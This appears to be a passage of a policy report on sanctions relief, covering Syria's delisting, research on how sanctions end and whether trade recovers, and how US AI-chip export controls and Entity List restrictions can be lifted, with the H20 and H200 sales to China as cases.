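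Grey-listing alone probably does not explain why banks stayed away. Hasnain Malik, a risk analyst in Dubai, told The National that it would not deter investors, since Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam were on the same list. But none of those countries has just come out of nearly 14 years of civil war with al-Qaeda's former allies in government. A bank could accept weak controls in Kuwait and still find them too risky in Syria, where it has more reason to worry about who receives the money.

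The war would have kept many investors away even without sanctions. The Syrian pound had fallen from about 50 to the dollar before the 2011 uprising to 13,000 in July 2026. A foreign company that built a power station would earn pounds from its customers but probably have to repay its loans in dollars, so a further fall in the pound could ruin it even if every customer paid. Malik expected governments, mainly in the Gulf states, Turkey and the United States, to lead investment in the first few years, which suggests that private lenders still found the risk too high.

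These causes overlap, but Syria's removal from the US terrorism list in August 2026 makes them easier to separate, because it changed US law but not the grey-listing, the war damage or the weak currency. If Western banks open accounts for Syrian banks over the following year, the listing was probably the main obstacle to payments. If they still refuse, Syria's own controls or the banks' lingering fear of US enforcement must matter more. Long-term loans are a poorer test, because lenders would hesitate over Syria's credit whatever the banks decided about payments.

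### Relief for a new government

Syria is weak evidence that a government can earn relief by giving in to sanctions. Assad never met American demands, and the relief went to the people who overthrew him. Three of the four countries on the original 1979 terrorism list, including Syria, left it after the government that had been listed was gone. South Yemen left when it merged with North Yemen in 1990, Iraq in 2004 after the fall of Saddam Hussein, and Syria after the fall of Assad. Only Libya, removed in 2006 after it ended its weapons programmes, left under the ruler who had been in power when it was listed.

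US law allows a government to leave the list without losing power. Katten explains that the president can certify either that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or that its government has not supported terrorism for six months and has promised not to in future. The statute requires the 45-day notice for the second option, which suggests that Trump used that option for Syria even though the leadership had changed.

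Al-Sharaa's record therefore partly explains the relief. His government cooperated against Islamic State and received relief in stages over more than a year, much as a target that keeps its promises should. But it had not created the policies that the United States objected to, so it gave up much less by changing them than Assad would have. American politicians also risked less by rewarding it. Syria's experience therefore gives a government that complies after decades as an adversary little reason to expect the same treatment from Congress.

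### How long sanctions last and how they end

Most sanctions end eventually. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2019) counted 292 cases of sanctions by the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organisations that were imposed from 1990 to 2015 or were already in force in 1990. About 85 percent had ended by 2018.

| Sender | Cases | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 8 years |
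| EU | 75 | 6 years |
| UN | 32 | 7 years |
| Regional organisations | 35 | 5 years |

The figure of 35 is the total minus the other cases. The difference in duration is partly due to the kind of dispute. Regional organisations and the EU often respond to coups, and the African Union usually lifts its sanctions soon after soldiers agree to restore civilian rule.

A later version of the data gives a lower share of ended sanctions. In *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, Attia and Grauvogel (2023) report that senders had lifted just over 73 percent of 399 cases by 2018. This larger sample includes recent sanctions that had little time to end before the count stopped.

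Vlasova, in *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, nevertheless calls lifting statistically rare. She cites a different source, the Global Sanctions Database, which lists 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, and points to the widening gap between the number of sanctions in force and the number newly imposed. But that gap can widen even when most sanctions end. If governments impose 100 sanctions every year and lift 80, the total in force grows by 20 a year while the number of new ones stays constant. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, use the same database and find that the numbers of new and lifted sanctions are comparable, and that sanctions last about five and a half years on average.

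Sanctions often end without the sender getting what it wanted. Fewer than half of the cases in GIGA's 2019 data ended with any meaningful concession by the target. By the stricter measure in GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, fewer than a third ended with the target accepting every demand. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court. The countries did not have to change their position, because Obama did not share his predecessor's aim.

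*The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) separates sanctions that ended because the sender gave up from those that ended because the target complied. It uses a competing-risks model, which treats each sanction as able to end either way and estimates what makes each ending more likely. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to give up when they had a new leader or were politically aligned with the target.

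A target that knows of these results might wait for the next election in the sender's country instead of making concessions. But an election can also bring in a leader who withdraws relief, as Iran found in 2018. Syria fits neither category well, because the sanctions ended after its government fell and the sender welcomed the new one.

### Design features that shorten sanctions

Sanctions with clearly stated conditions for removal tend to end sooner, according to Attia and Grauvogel. They coded official documents instead of press reports, which let them record whether each sanction had an expiry date, a review or a stated requirement for ending it. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or set up bodies to monitor the sanctions.

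The United States designs its sanctions poorly. According to GIGA, about 5 percent of its sanctions decisions contained an expiry date, about 10 percent provided for a review, and more than a third of the documents stated no clear objective. Most UN cases had both a review and clear requirements for relief, but UN sanctions were still only a year shorter on average than American ones. These features therefore cannot make up for a hard dispute or a divided Security Council.

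The link between clear conditions and shorter sanctions may not be entirely causal. A sender that wants a coup reversed can state its demand in one sentence and quickly see whether the target has met it. It is harder to specify when a rival has stopped being dangerous, and sanctions with that aim would be hard to end however the conditions were written. Similarly, monitoring bodies could accompany long sanctions because senders create such bodies for difficult disputes.

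Ending sanctions is harder to coordinate when several senders impose them. More than 50 of the 109 countries in GIGA's data faced sanctions from more than one sender at once, and the senders lifted them in the same year in fewer than a third of such cases. In Zimbabwe, the EU eased its sanctions while the United States kept its own, and people there tended to confuse the two. Syria also had to wait for the United States after the EU had acted, but for months instead of years.

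### Whether trade comes back

On average, trade recovers after sanctions end. Kwon and colleagues compared trade within 795 pairs of countries whose complete trade sanctions ended before 2019 with trade within more than 46,000 pairs that never had such sanctions. They accounted for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession, and for lasting features of each pair, such as distance. The sanctions cut a pair's trade by about 58 percent. After the sanctions ended, trade approached its earlier level within roughly a year, and the average remaining effect was close to zero.

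The 95 percent range around that average runs from roughly 30 percent below the earlier level of trade to 65 percent above it, so large losses are still possible. Models that handle very small trade flows differently, used as a check, estimate that trade after lifting was below its earlier level, but these estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a full recovery.

Trade rose above its earlier level after sanctions that lasted six years or less, but showed little sign of a full recovery after longer ones. Firms may find other suppliers during a long sanction and have little reason to switch back. This would be bad news for Syria, where the oldest of the revoked orders dated from 2004, although the main sample includes no sanctions longer than 14 years. The result for long sanctions also depends on few episodes. The data group sanctions by the years they began and ended, and one group supplies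 more than half of all the observations of long sanctions in force.

Trade also recovered better when both countries had belonged to the World Trade Organization before the sanctions, and less well when the sanctions had failed to achieve their aim. The second result is mildly encouraging for targets that comply, but it could also arise because sanctions tend to fail in the most bitter disputes, where companies would be slow to return whatever the target did.

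Sanctions relief can affect public spending as well as trade. In *Recovering from economic coercion*, Allen and Webb (2025) examined government health spending from 1980 to 2018 and found that it readjusted after sanctions ended, as trade and revenue rose, but that the effort faded with time. *The Determinants of Post-Sanctions Economic Recovery* (2025), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examines why some countries recover quickly while others stagnate for years. It describes the aftermath of sanctions as understudied, so the evidence on recovery is much thinner than the evidence on how sanctions begin.

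### How often relief fails

None of these data can show how often promised relief fails to arrive. Measuring that would require a list of agreements in which a sender promised relief, a judgement on whether each target complied, and a record of what it then received. The GIGA data record when governments end sanctions, so a target that complied and got nothing would appear as a country still under sanctions. Iran in 2016 counts as a case of ended nuclear sanctions, even though most large banks avoided doing business there. Dorussen and Mo's older data on the duration of sanctions have the same limitation.

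Kwon and colleagues include only sanctions that ended, so their trade data exclude every target still waiting for legal relief. They also drop the years after a sender reimposes complete trade sanctions, so their estimate does not capture what a target loses when relief is withdrawn.

The claim that promised relief often fails to arrive therefore rests on case studies, and researchers tend to choose cases where something went wrong. It fairly describes negotiated relief from US financial sanctions, where Iran and North Korea both received less than they had expected. Applying it to all sanctions would be wrong, because most end within a decade and trade usually returns after the shorter ones.

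## Who can lift US chip controls and Entity List restrictions

A US president can lift most restrictions on AI chips without a vote in Congress, because BIS wrote them as regulations and can rewrite them. Congress has written only a few of the restrictions on Chinese technology companies into statute. It may soon add another, because by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China into the annual defence bill.

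### The restrictions and who can end them

The Export Controls Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 BIS used this power to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, such as those made in Taiwan for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

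| Restriction | Who imposed it | Legal authority | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI chips going to China | BIS, 2022 | Export Controls Act of 2018 | BIS, by a new rule |
| Licences for chipmaking tools going to China | BIS, 2022 | The same act | BIS, by a new rule |
| Licences for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | BIS, November 2026 | The same act | BIS, by a new rule |
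| Entity List | A committee of government departments | The same act | The committee for each name, or the president |
| Huawei's place on the Entity List | The committee, 2019 | The same act, with conditions from the 2020 defence act | The commerce secretary, after certifying that the conditions hold |
| Ban on federal purchases from Huawei and ZTE | Congress, 2018 | Section 889 of the 2019 defence act | Congress |
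| List of Chinese military companies | The Department of Defense | Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act | The department for each name, Congress for the list itself |

A licence requirement can work as a ban or as a formality, depending on how readily BIS approves applications. The president can therefore ease the controls without changing any rule. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell models.

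Some buyers need relief from two restrictions. If BIS took a Chinese chip designer off the Entity List, the company could buy ordinary American software without a licence but would still need one for an advanced AI chip. If BIS instead ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, Huawei would still need a licence for them because it is on the Entity List.

Washington also cannot lift every control on chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron, introduced their own export licensing requirements in 2023, and only those governments can withdraw them.

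### How a company leaves the Entity List

In August 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) issued a rule giving companies an explicit right to ask for removal from the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee decides these requests. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

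Suppose all five departments vote on a removal, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of favouring it. A majority would favour it about 94 percent of the time, but all five would agree only about 33 percent of the time. Departments of one government influence one another, so the real gap between majority and unanimous support is probably smaller.

The committee likewise needs a unanimous vote to grant foreign buyers trusted status but only a majority to withdraw it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. Buyers with that status can receive specified goods without separate licences.

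An applicant for removal must write in English and give reasons, but the regulations do not specify what it has to prove. In its regular reviews, the committee considers whether a party still meets the criteria for listing, so an applicant would normally argue that it no longer does. That can be difficult, because the list covers parties that pose a "significant risk of being or becoming involved" in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Even a company that can document that it has stopped selling to a weapons laboratory cannot easily prove that it won't resume.

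The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a request, unless it unanimously agrees to wait, but the rules set no deadline for circulating the request. A company that loses has no right of appeal within BIS.

A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies, which do not need unanimity, and then to the president. One department can therefore delay, but not prevent, a removal that the president wants. If nobody in government takes up the company's case, a single objection keeps the company on the list.

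Few listed companies seem to apply for removal. In a 2020 notice, *Procedure for Parties on the Entity List and Unverified List*, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that five parties a year would ask to leave either list or change their entries. By then it had added more than 150 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Companies may expect a refusal, or may not need American goods enough to apply.

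Some removal requests succeed. In March 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) removed five parties in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates after reviewing information they had supplied. Four other cases suggest how long a removal can take.

| Party | Listed | Removed | Wait | What came before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months | It began leaving countries where governments could misuse its products |
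| ZTE | March 2016 | March 2017 | 1 year | It pleaded guilty to export violations and accepted penalties |
| The forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | June 2020 | November 2023 | About 3.5 years | China agreed to cooperate against the fentanyl trade |
| Three Indian nuclear organisations | Late 1990s | January 2025 | More than 25 years | The United States and India expanded civil nuclear cooperation |

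These prominent cases may not be typical. Sandvine and ZTE left the list after dealing with the conduct that had put them on it. BIS had listed the forensic institute over alleged abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but removed it as part of a bargain over drugs, without the institute having dealt with the alleged conduct. This precedent is useful to a government negotiating with Washington because it shows that a president can trade removal from the list for something unrelated. It also means that correcting the original conduct may be neither necessary nor sufficient for removal.

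### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, still faced a possible ban on American supplies after its removal from the Entity List. In March 2017 it had agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and other offences. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods, but suspended the ban as long as the company kept to the settlement.

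In April 2018 BIS brought the ban into force. ZTE had told the agency that it had disciplined the employees responsible, but it had paid nearly all of them full bonuses. Without American chips, the company could not make much of its equipment. By 9 May it had suspended its main operations, according to Mulligan and Linebaugh's *Huawei and U.S. Law* (2021), a survey for Congress.

Four days later President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". In June the Commerce Department announced a new settlement that required ZTE to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and, for ten years, employ compliance monitors chosen by the department. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE made the escrow payment, but kept a new ten-year ban in reserve.

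Senators from both parties tried to reverse the ZTE settlement. They amended the annual defence bill to restore the earlier penalties, and the Senate passed the bill by 85 votes to 10 on 18 June. That count overstates support for the amendment, since senators were voting on the whole bill. The White House opposed the amendment, and the House bill did not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped it in July but kept a ban on federal purchases from ZTE and Huawei.

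Some features of the ZTE settlement would also be useful in relief for a state. ZTE had to complete concrete steps before the ban ended, monitors could check its later conduct, and BIS kept a penalty in reserve for a second breach. But the settlement came quickly largely because the US president wanted to do Xi a favour, and the Senate clause could have cancelled it within weeks.

### What Congress has fixed in statute

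The purchasing ban became section 889 of the 2019 defence act. Its first part stops federal agencies from buying systems in which equipment from Huawei, ZTE or three other named Chinese companies is an essential component. The second part stops agencies from dealing with contractors that use such equipment in their own systems, even if the contractors sell none of it to the government. An American engineering firm could therefore lose a defence contract because its offices use Huawei switches.

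An agency head can waive the ban once for a contractor, for up to two years, if the contractor has a plan to remove the equipment. The director of national intelligence has a broader waiver power. These waivers give customers more time but do not release Huawei from the ban. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally punished a named company without trial, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020.

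Section 889 is the hardest of the existing restrictions to lift, but it concerns what the US government buys, not who can sell chips to Huawei. The Entity List blocks those sales, and in the 2020 defence act Congress made it harder to remove Huawei from the list. Members of both parties had worried that Trump would soften restrictions on China in trade talks, according to the trade publication Inside Defense.

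Before removing Huawei from the Entity List, the commerce secretary must certify that the company has sufficiently resolved the charges behind its listing and any other charges of breaking US sanctions. The secretary must also certify that regulations adequately protect American telecommunications from dangerous imports and exports, and that the department has reduced other threats from Huawei as far as possible. Huawei can try to settle the charges, but only the US government can meet the last two conditions.

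An earlier version was stricter about conduct. Gallagher's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–19*, offered in the House in 2019, would have required the secretary to certify that neither Huawei nor its senior officers had broken US or UN sanctions over a five-year period. The final text lets Huawei settle past violations rather than wait until they fall outside that period.

The president keeps much control because the secretary who certifies that the conditions are met works for him. Congress does not have to approve the removal. The law firm Orrick's *New Syria North Korea and Other Sanctions Provisions Enacted* (2019) stated only that the act "purports to restrict" the administration's discretion.

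The act also leaves the president free to license sales to Huawei without removing it from the Entity List, as long as the department reports regularly on the licences. In 2019, BIS had already temporarily licensed exports needed to maintain existing Huawei networks and phones. In the 2017 Russia sanctions law, by contrast, Congress gave itself the power to review any licence that significantly changes policy.

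Under Section 1260H, Congress requires the Department of Defense to list "Chinese military companies", but the department decides which companies are on the list. Listing does not itself impose sanctions, though other laws bar the department from buying from listed companies. Those bans take effect in stages.

On 13 February 2026 the department posted a new version of the list and withdrew it about an hour later. The new version added the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and removed two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, according to The Straits Times' *US withdraws newly updated list of firms allegedly aiding China’s military*. The removals angered legislators and former officials who favour a harder line on China. The department could legally drop both chip makers, but doing so was politically difficult even during a trade truce.

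Companies can also challenge a listing in court. The department put Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list in January 2021. Xiaomi won a preliminary ruling that March, and the government agreed to drop the designation in May. This required no political bargain, but other companies have lost similar cases.

The Pentagon list does not bar chip sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records in which the Commerce Department approved 150,000 AI chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both companies are on the list. China still objects to the listings. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in June China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations after the United States put more Chinese companies on the list.

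### The rule on affiliates

The Entity List traditionally applied only to the parties named on it, so a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could still buy American goods unless they needed a licence for another reason. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own a stake of 50 percent or more. BIS modelled this test on OFAC's rule for blocked persons, according to The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*.

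A subsidiary could escape the restrictions if its listed owners sold enough shares to bring their stake below 50 percent. It could also ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry, but that would take a unanimous vote.

The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. After Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

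When the suspension's first year ended in November 2026, BIS extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended their truce. BIS did not repeal or change the rule, so the restrictions will return automatically without further action, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warns exporters.

This legal relief arrived promptly, and both governments could enforce it because each could restore its own restriction if the other cheated. But a company that needs four months to test and install a machine at a Chinese factory could not be sure that it would finish before the deadline or be allowed to send spare parts afterwards.

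The administration also gave China some informal relief by not listing companies. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that the interagency committee approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others to the Entity List in 2025. The Commerce Department then held off publishing the additions to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By June 2026, it had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

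Companies can hardly rely on that kind of restraint, though it is easy to grant. DeepSeek received no licence or written promise, and the department could publish the listing on any day. In November 2026 the department resumed listing companies, adding Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six other companies in South-East Asia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

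### The chip bills of 2026

The Megaspeed case strengthened a campaign in Congress to take some chip decisions away from the president. Legislators also objected to how the administration had written its licence terms. According to a House committee's summary of testimony, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia, which then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), which reported the summary.

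| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad | Leaders approved it for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders approved it for the final defence bill |
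| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking tools, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US rules abroad | Leaders approved it for the final defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips | Negotiators removed it from the defence bill in 2025 |

Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, then turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act and got it into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

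The OVERWATCH proposal has become much more restrictive since its introduction. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the first House version, which a committee approved 42 to 2 in January. It would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by enacting a joint resolution. As in the Iran review, 34 senators could have protected a sale by sustaining a presidential veto.

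A ban in statute would reverse that advantage, but accounts differ on how long it would last. Lau and colleagues described the revised ban as permanent on 1 December, while Eastland reported three days later that it would last at least 18 months. If an 18-month ban became law in December 2026, it would end around June 2028 unless Congress renewed it.

The other two bills would limit the president less directly. The Chip Security Act would still let him license a sale as long as the chip had the required tracking or monitoring. The MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned that servicing.

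None of this was law on 4 December. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach the bills, but both houses still had to pass the final package. Shortly before that news, an advocate of tighter rules had given at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

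Marketplace also quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, who thinks Trump will have to sign the defence bill because he wants its military spending. He probably will, but he vetoed the 2021 defence bill, and Congress passed it over his veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a chip provision is much more likely to become law in that bill than on its own. The repeal of the Caesar Act sanctions on Syria became law as part of a defence bill in 2025.

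An opinion article, The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, supports the bills because they would stop a future president from trading the controls away. But they would also prevent useful trades. In the affiliates truce, the United States got China to suspend its restrictions on rare earths by suspending one export rule, which no president could have done if the rule had been a statute. Supporters of the bills can reply that legislators would have little reason to bind a president whose bargains they trusted.

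### Chip controls and Iran sanctions compared

As the law stood in early December 2026, a president could lift chip controls much more easily than the Iran sanctions. President Obama could waive the Iran statutes only after a congressional review, while Trump allowed the H200 sales with no comparable review. Apart from the special conditions on Huawei, Trump could also end the main chip rules completely without Congress. Ending all US sanctions on Iran would require Congress to change several laws.

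A later president could restore the chip controls as easily as an earlier one lifted them. The Export Controls Act has no expiry date, so the new president would not need to declare an emergency or ask Congress for new authority. For a state that complied with an agreement, legal relief from chip controls would therefore be easier to obtain than Iran's relief was, but no less vulnerable to reversal by the next president.

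The AI OVERWATCH Act could make restrictions on the most advanced chips harder to lift than sanctions on Iranian oil were in 2016. Obama could waive the oil sanctions, but a president could not waive a statutory ban that had no exception. The final text may still include one. If it does not, and the ban lasts 18 months, a president who reached an agreement with China in early 2027 could offer H200 chips immediately but would need a new law to offer Blackwells before mid-2028.

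## Whether chip sales resume once they are allowed

The United States allowed Nvidia to sell two restricted AI chips to China, the H20 in July 2025 and the more powerful H200 that December. Both times sales stayed far below what Nvidia had hoped for. As with Iran in 2016, permission alone did not restore trade. But Iran wanted business that foreign banks refused to handle, whereas Nvidia lobbied to sell its chips and China's own government was the main obstacle.

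Neither opening rewarded China for complying with an agreement. President Trump allowed the H200 sales after trade talks with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The two cases therefore help show whether trade follows legal relief, but they are poor evidence of whether Washington would keep a promise to a state that had complied.

### How Nvidia's position differs from a bank's

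Nvidia has much more to gain from a newly legal chip sale than a bank has from processing a payment. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the roughly 75 percent gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter, those sales would have earned about $1.8 billion in gross profit.

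Suppose a mistake could cost Nvidia $65 billion, its entire net income for that quarter. By the formula used earlier for banks, the sales would still be worth making if the chance of that penalty was below about 2.8 percent, whereas the bank in that example had to refuse at 0.17 percent. A company in Nvidia's position has good reason to pay for lawyers, apply for licences and press the government to change its rules.

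However, China now matters much less to Nvidia than it used to. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia once put China's share of its data-centre revenue at 20 to 25 percent.

Nvidia also has other buyers. In November 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said new US limits on sales to foreign data centres would not reduce total revenue because of a backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia can use the same factory capacity for another customer, losing a Chinese order costs it far less than the order's full profit. Like a European bank deciding whether to do business with Iran, it then has little to gain from the sale compared with what it could lose in the United States.

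### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance below the limits in the American rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence anyway. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant licences. In August it announced that, in return, Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales in China.

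Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter to October, roughly 1 percent of the level before the restriction. Licensing delays explain some of the shortfall, since Nvidia's customers began receiving licences only weeks after the reversal. But by then Beijing had turned against the chip. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Kress told investors that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

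The ban lasted only about three months, but it showed Chinese buyers that Washington could cut off even a chip built to comply with U.S. rules.

### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny H200 licences and began reviewing each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. Chinese buyers had to screen for compliance with export rules, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

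The testing also brought the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent import tariff before they went on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff was a legally safer way to take a share than the H20 arrangement.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The first two rows below cover both chips and come from J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The others cover only the H200 and come from unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

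| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, awaiting entry to mainland China | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 | In the months before November 2026 |

In May the records still marked the approved orders as "not shipped" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered both Hong Kong and the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain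 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). If the reported total is right, most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore have arrived after mid-July.

That total of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in China's unofficial market, up from about $300,000 a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged $30,000 per chip, its $2.4 billion of sales would cover 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the sources overstated the number.

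According to The Vanguard USA, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

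### Licences, supply and Beijing's approval

US licensing was the main obstacle in the first half of 2026. An Nvidia spokesperson said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), an article on a partisan website. A delay that long hurts chip buyers more than oil buyers, because oil stays just as useful while chips fall further behind the newest models. The H200 was two generations old by November.

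BIS also approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell. For example, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, and the records show approval for 75,000. The gap may exaggerate how much trade the limits prevented, because companies that expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

There is less evidence that production held sales back. The conditions on American supply could have limited exports. If the cap counts only H200s, the number Nvidia may ship to China will fall as American customers switch to newer chips. But a shortage of H200s cannot explain why so many were sitting in Hong Kong in November.

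By the autumn, Beijing was restricting sales more tightly than Washington. CNA cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. That would be less than a quarter of the number of chips Washington had already approved, though the American figure includes AMD chips.

Chinese companies evidently wanted more computing power than their government let them import. The price of H200 servers had tripled, and some buyers were obtaining chips through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Some of those orders may not be delivered, but they far exceed the $2.4 billion of licensed sales.

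Until 16 November 2026, these companies could also rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which could buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* explains that the Trump administration allowed this trade to grow when it decided in 2025 not to enforce a worldwide licence requirement. A company that could rent newer chips in Malaysia had less need for H200s at home, so the low direct sales understate how much American computing power reached Chinese companies.

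### Why a government might turn down relief

A government may turn down sanctions relief if it expects to lose it later. Suppose American chips are worth 10 units a year to a country's AI companies, while its own chips are worth 6. Buying American chips this year would gain the country 4 units. But domestic chipmakers improve by winning orders, and if they win this year's orders, their chips will be worth 9 units instead of 6 in each of the next three years. If the government expects to lose access to American chips after this year, it does better to buy domestic chips now, giving up 4 units to gain 9 over the following three years.

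If American access continues, the improvement in domestic chips makes little difference, because the companies can keep buying the better American ones. If Washington withdraws access after the first year, they have to rely on domestic chips worth 3 a year less than they could have been, a loss of 9 over three years. The country should therefore turn down the American chips if it puts the chance of withdrawal above four in nine, or about 44 percent. The same risk reduces the value of relief to investors, but a buyer who accepts the chips also gives up a chance to build an alternative.

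Better domestic chips make it easier for a country to refuse foreign ones. If its domestic chips were already worth 7, and winning this year's orders would raise that to 10, the country should refuse once the risk passed 33 percent. An offer that was attractive in 2022 may therefore be worth refusing five years later, even if the sender is no less reliable.

The Chinese companies would not necessarily make the same choice as Beijing. Each gets the full benefit of the chips it buys this year but would bear only a small part of the harm if the country later depended on a foreign supplier. This may be why Beijing used import approvals instead of leaving the decision to them.

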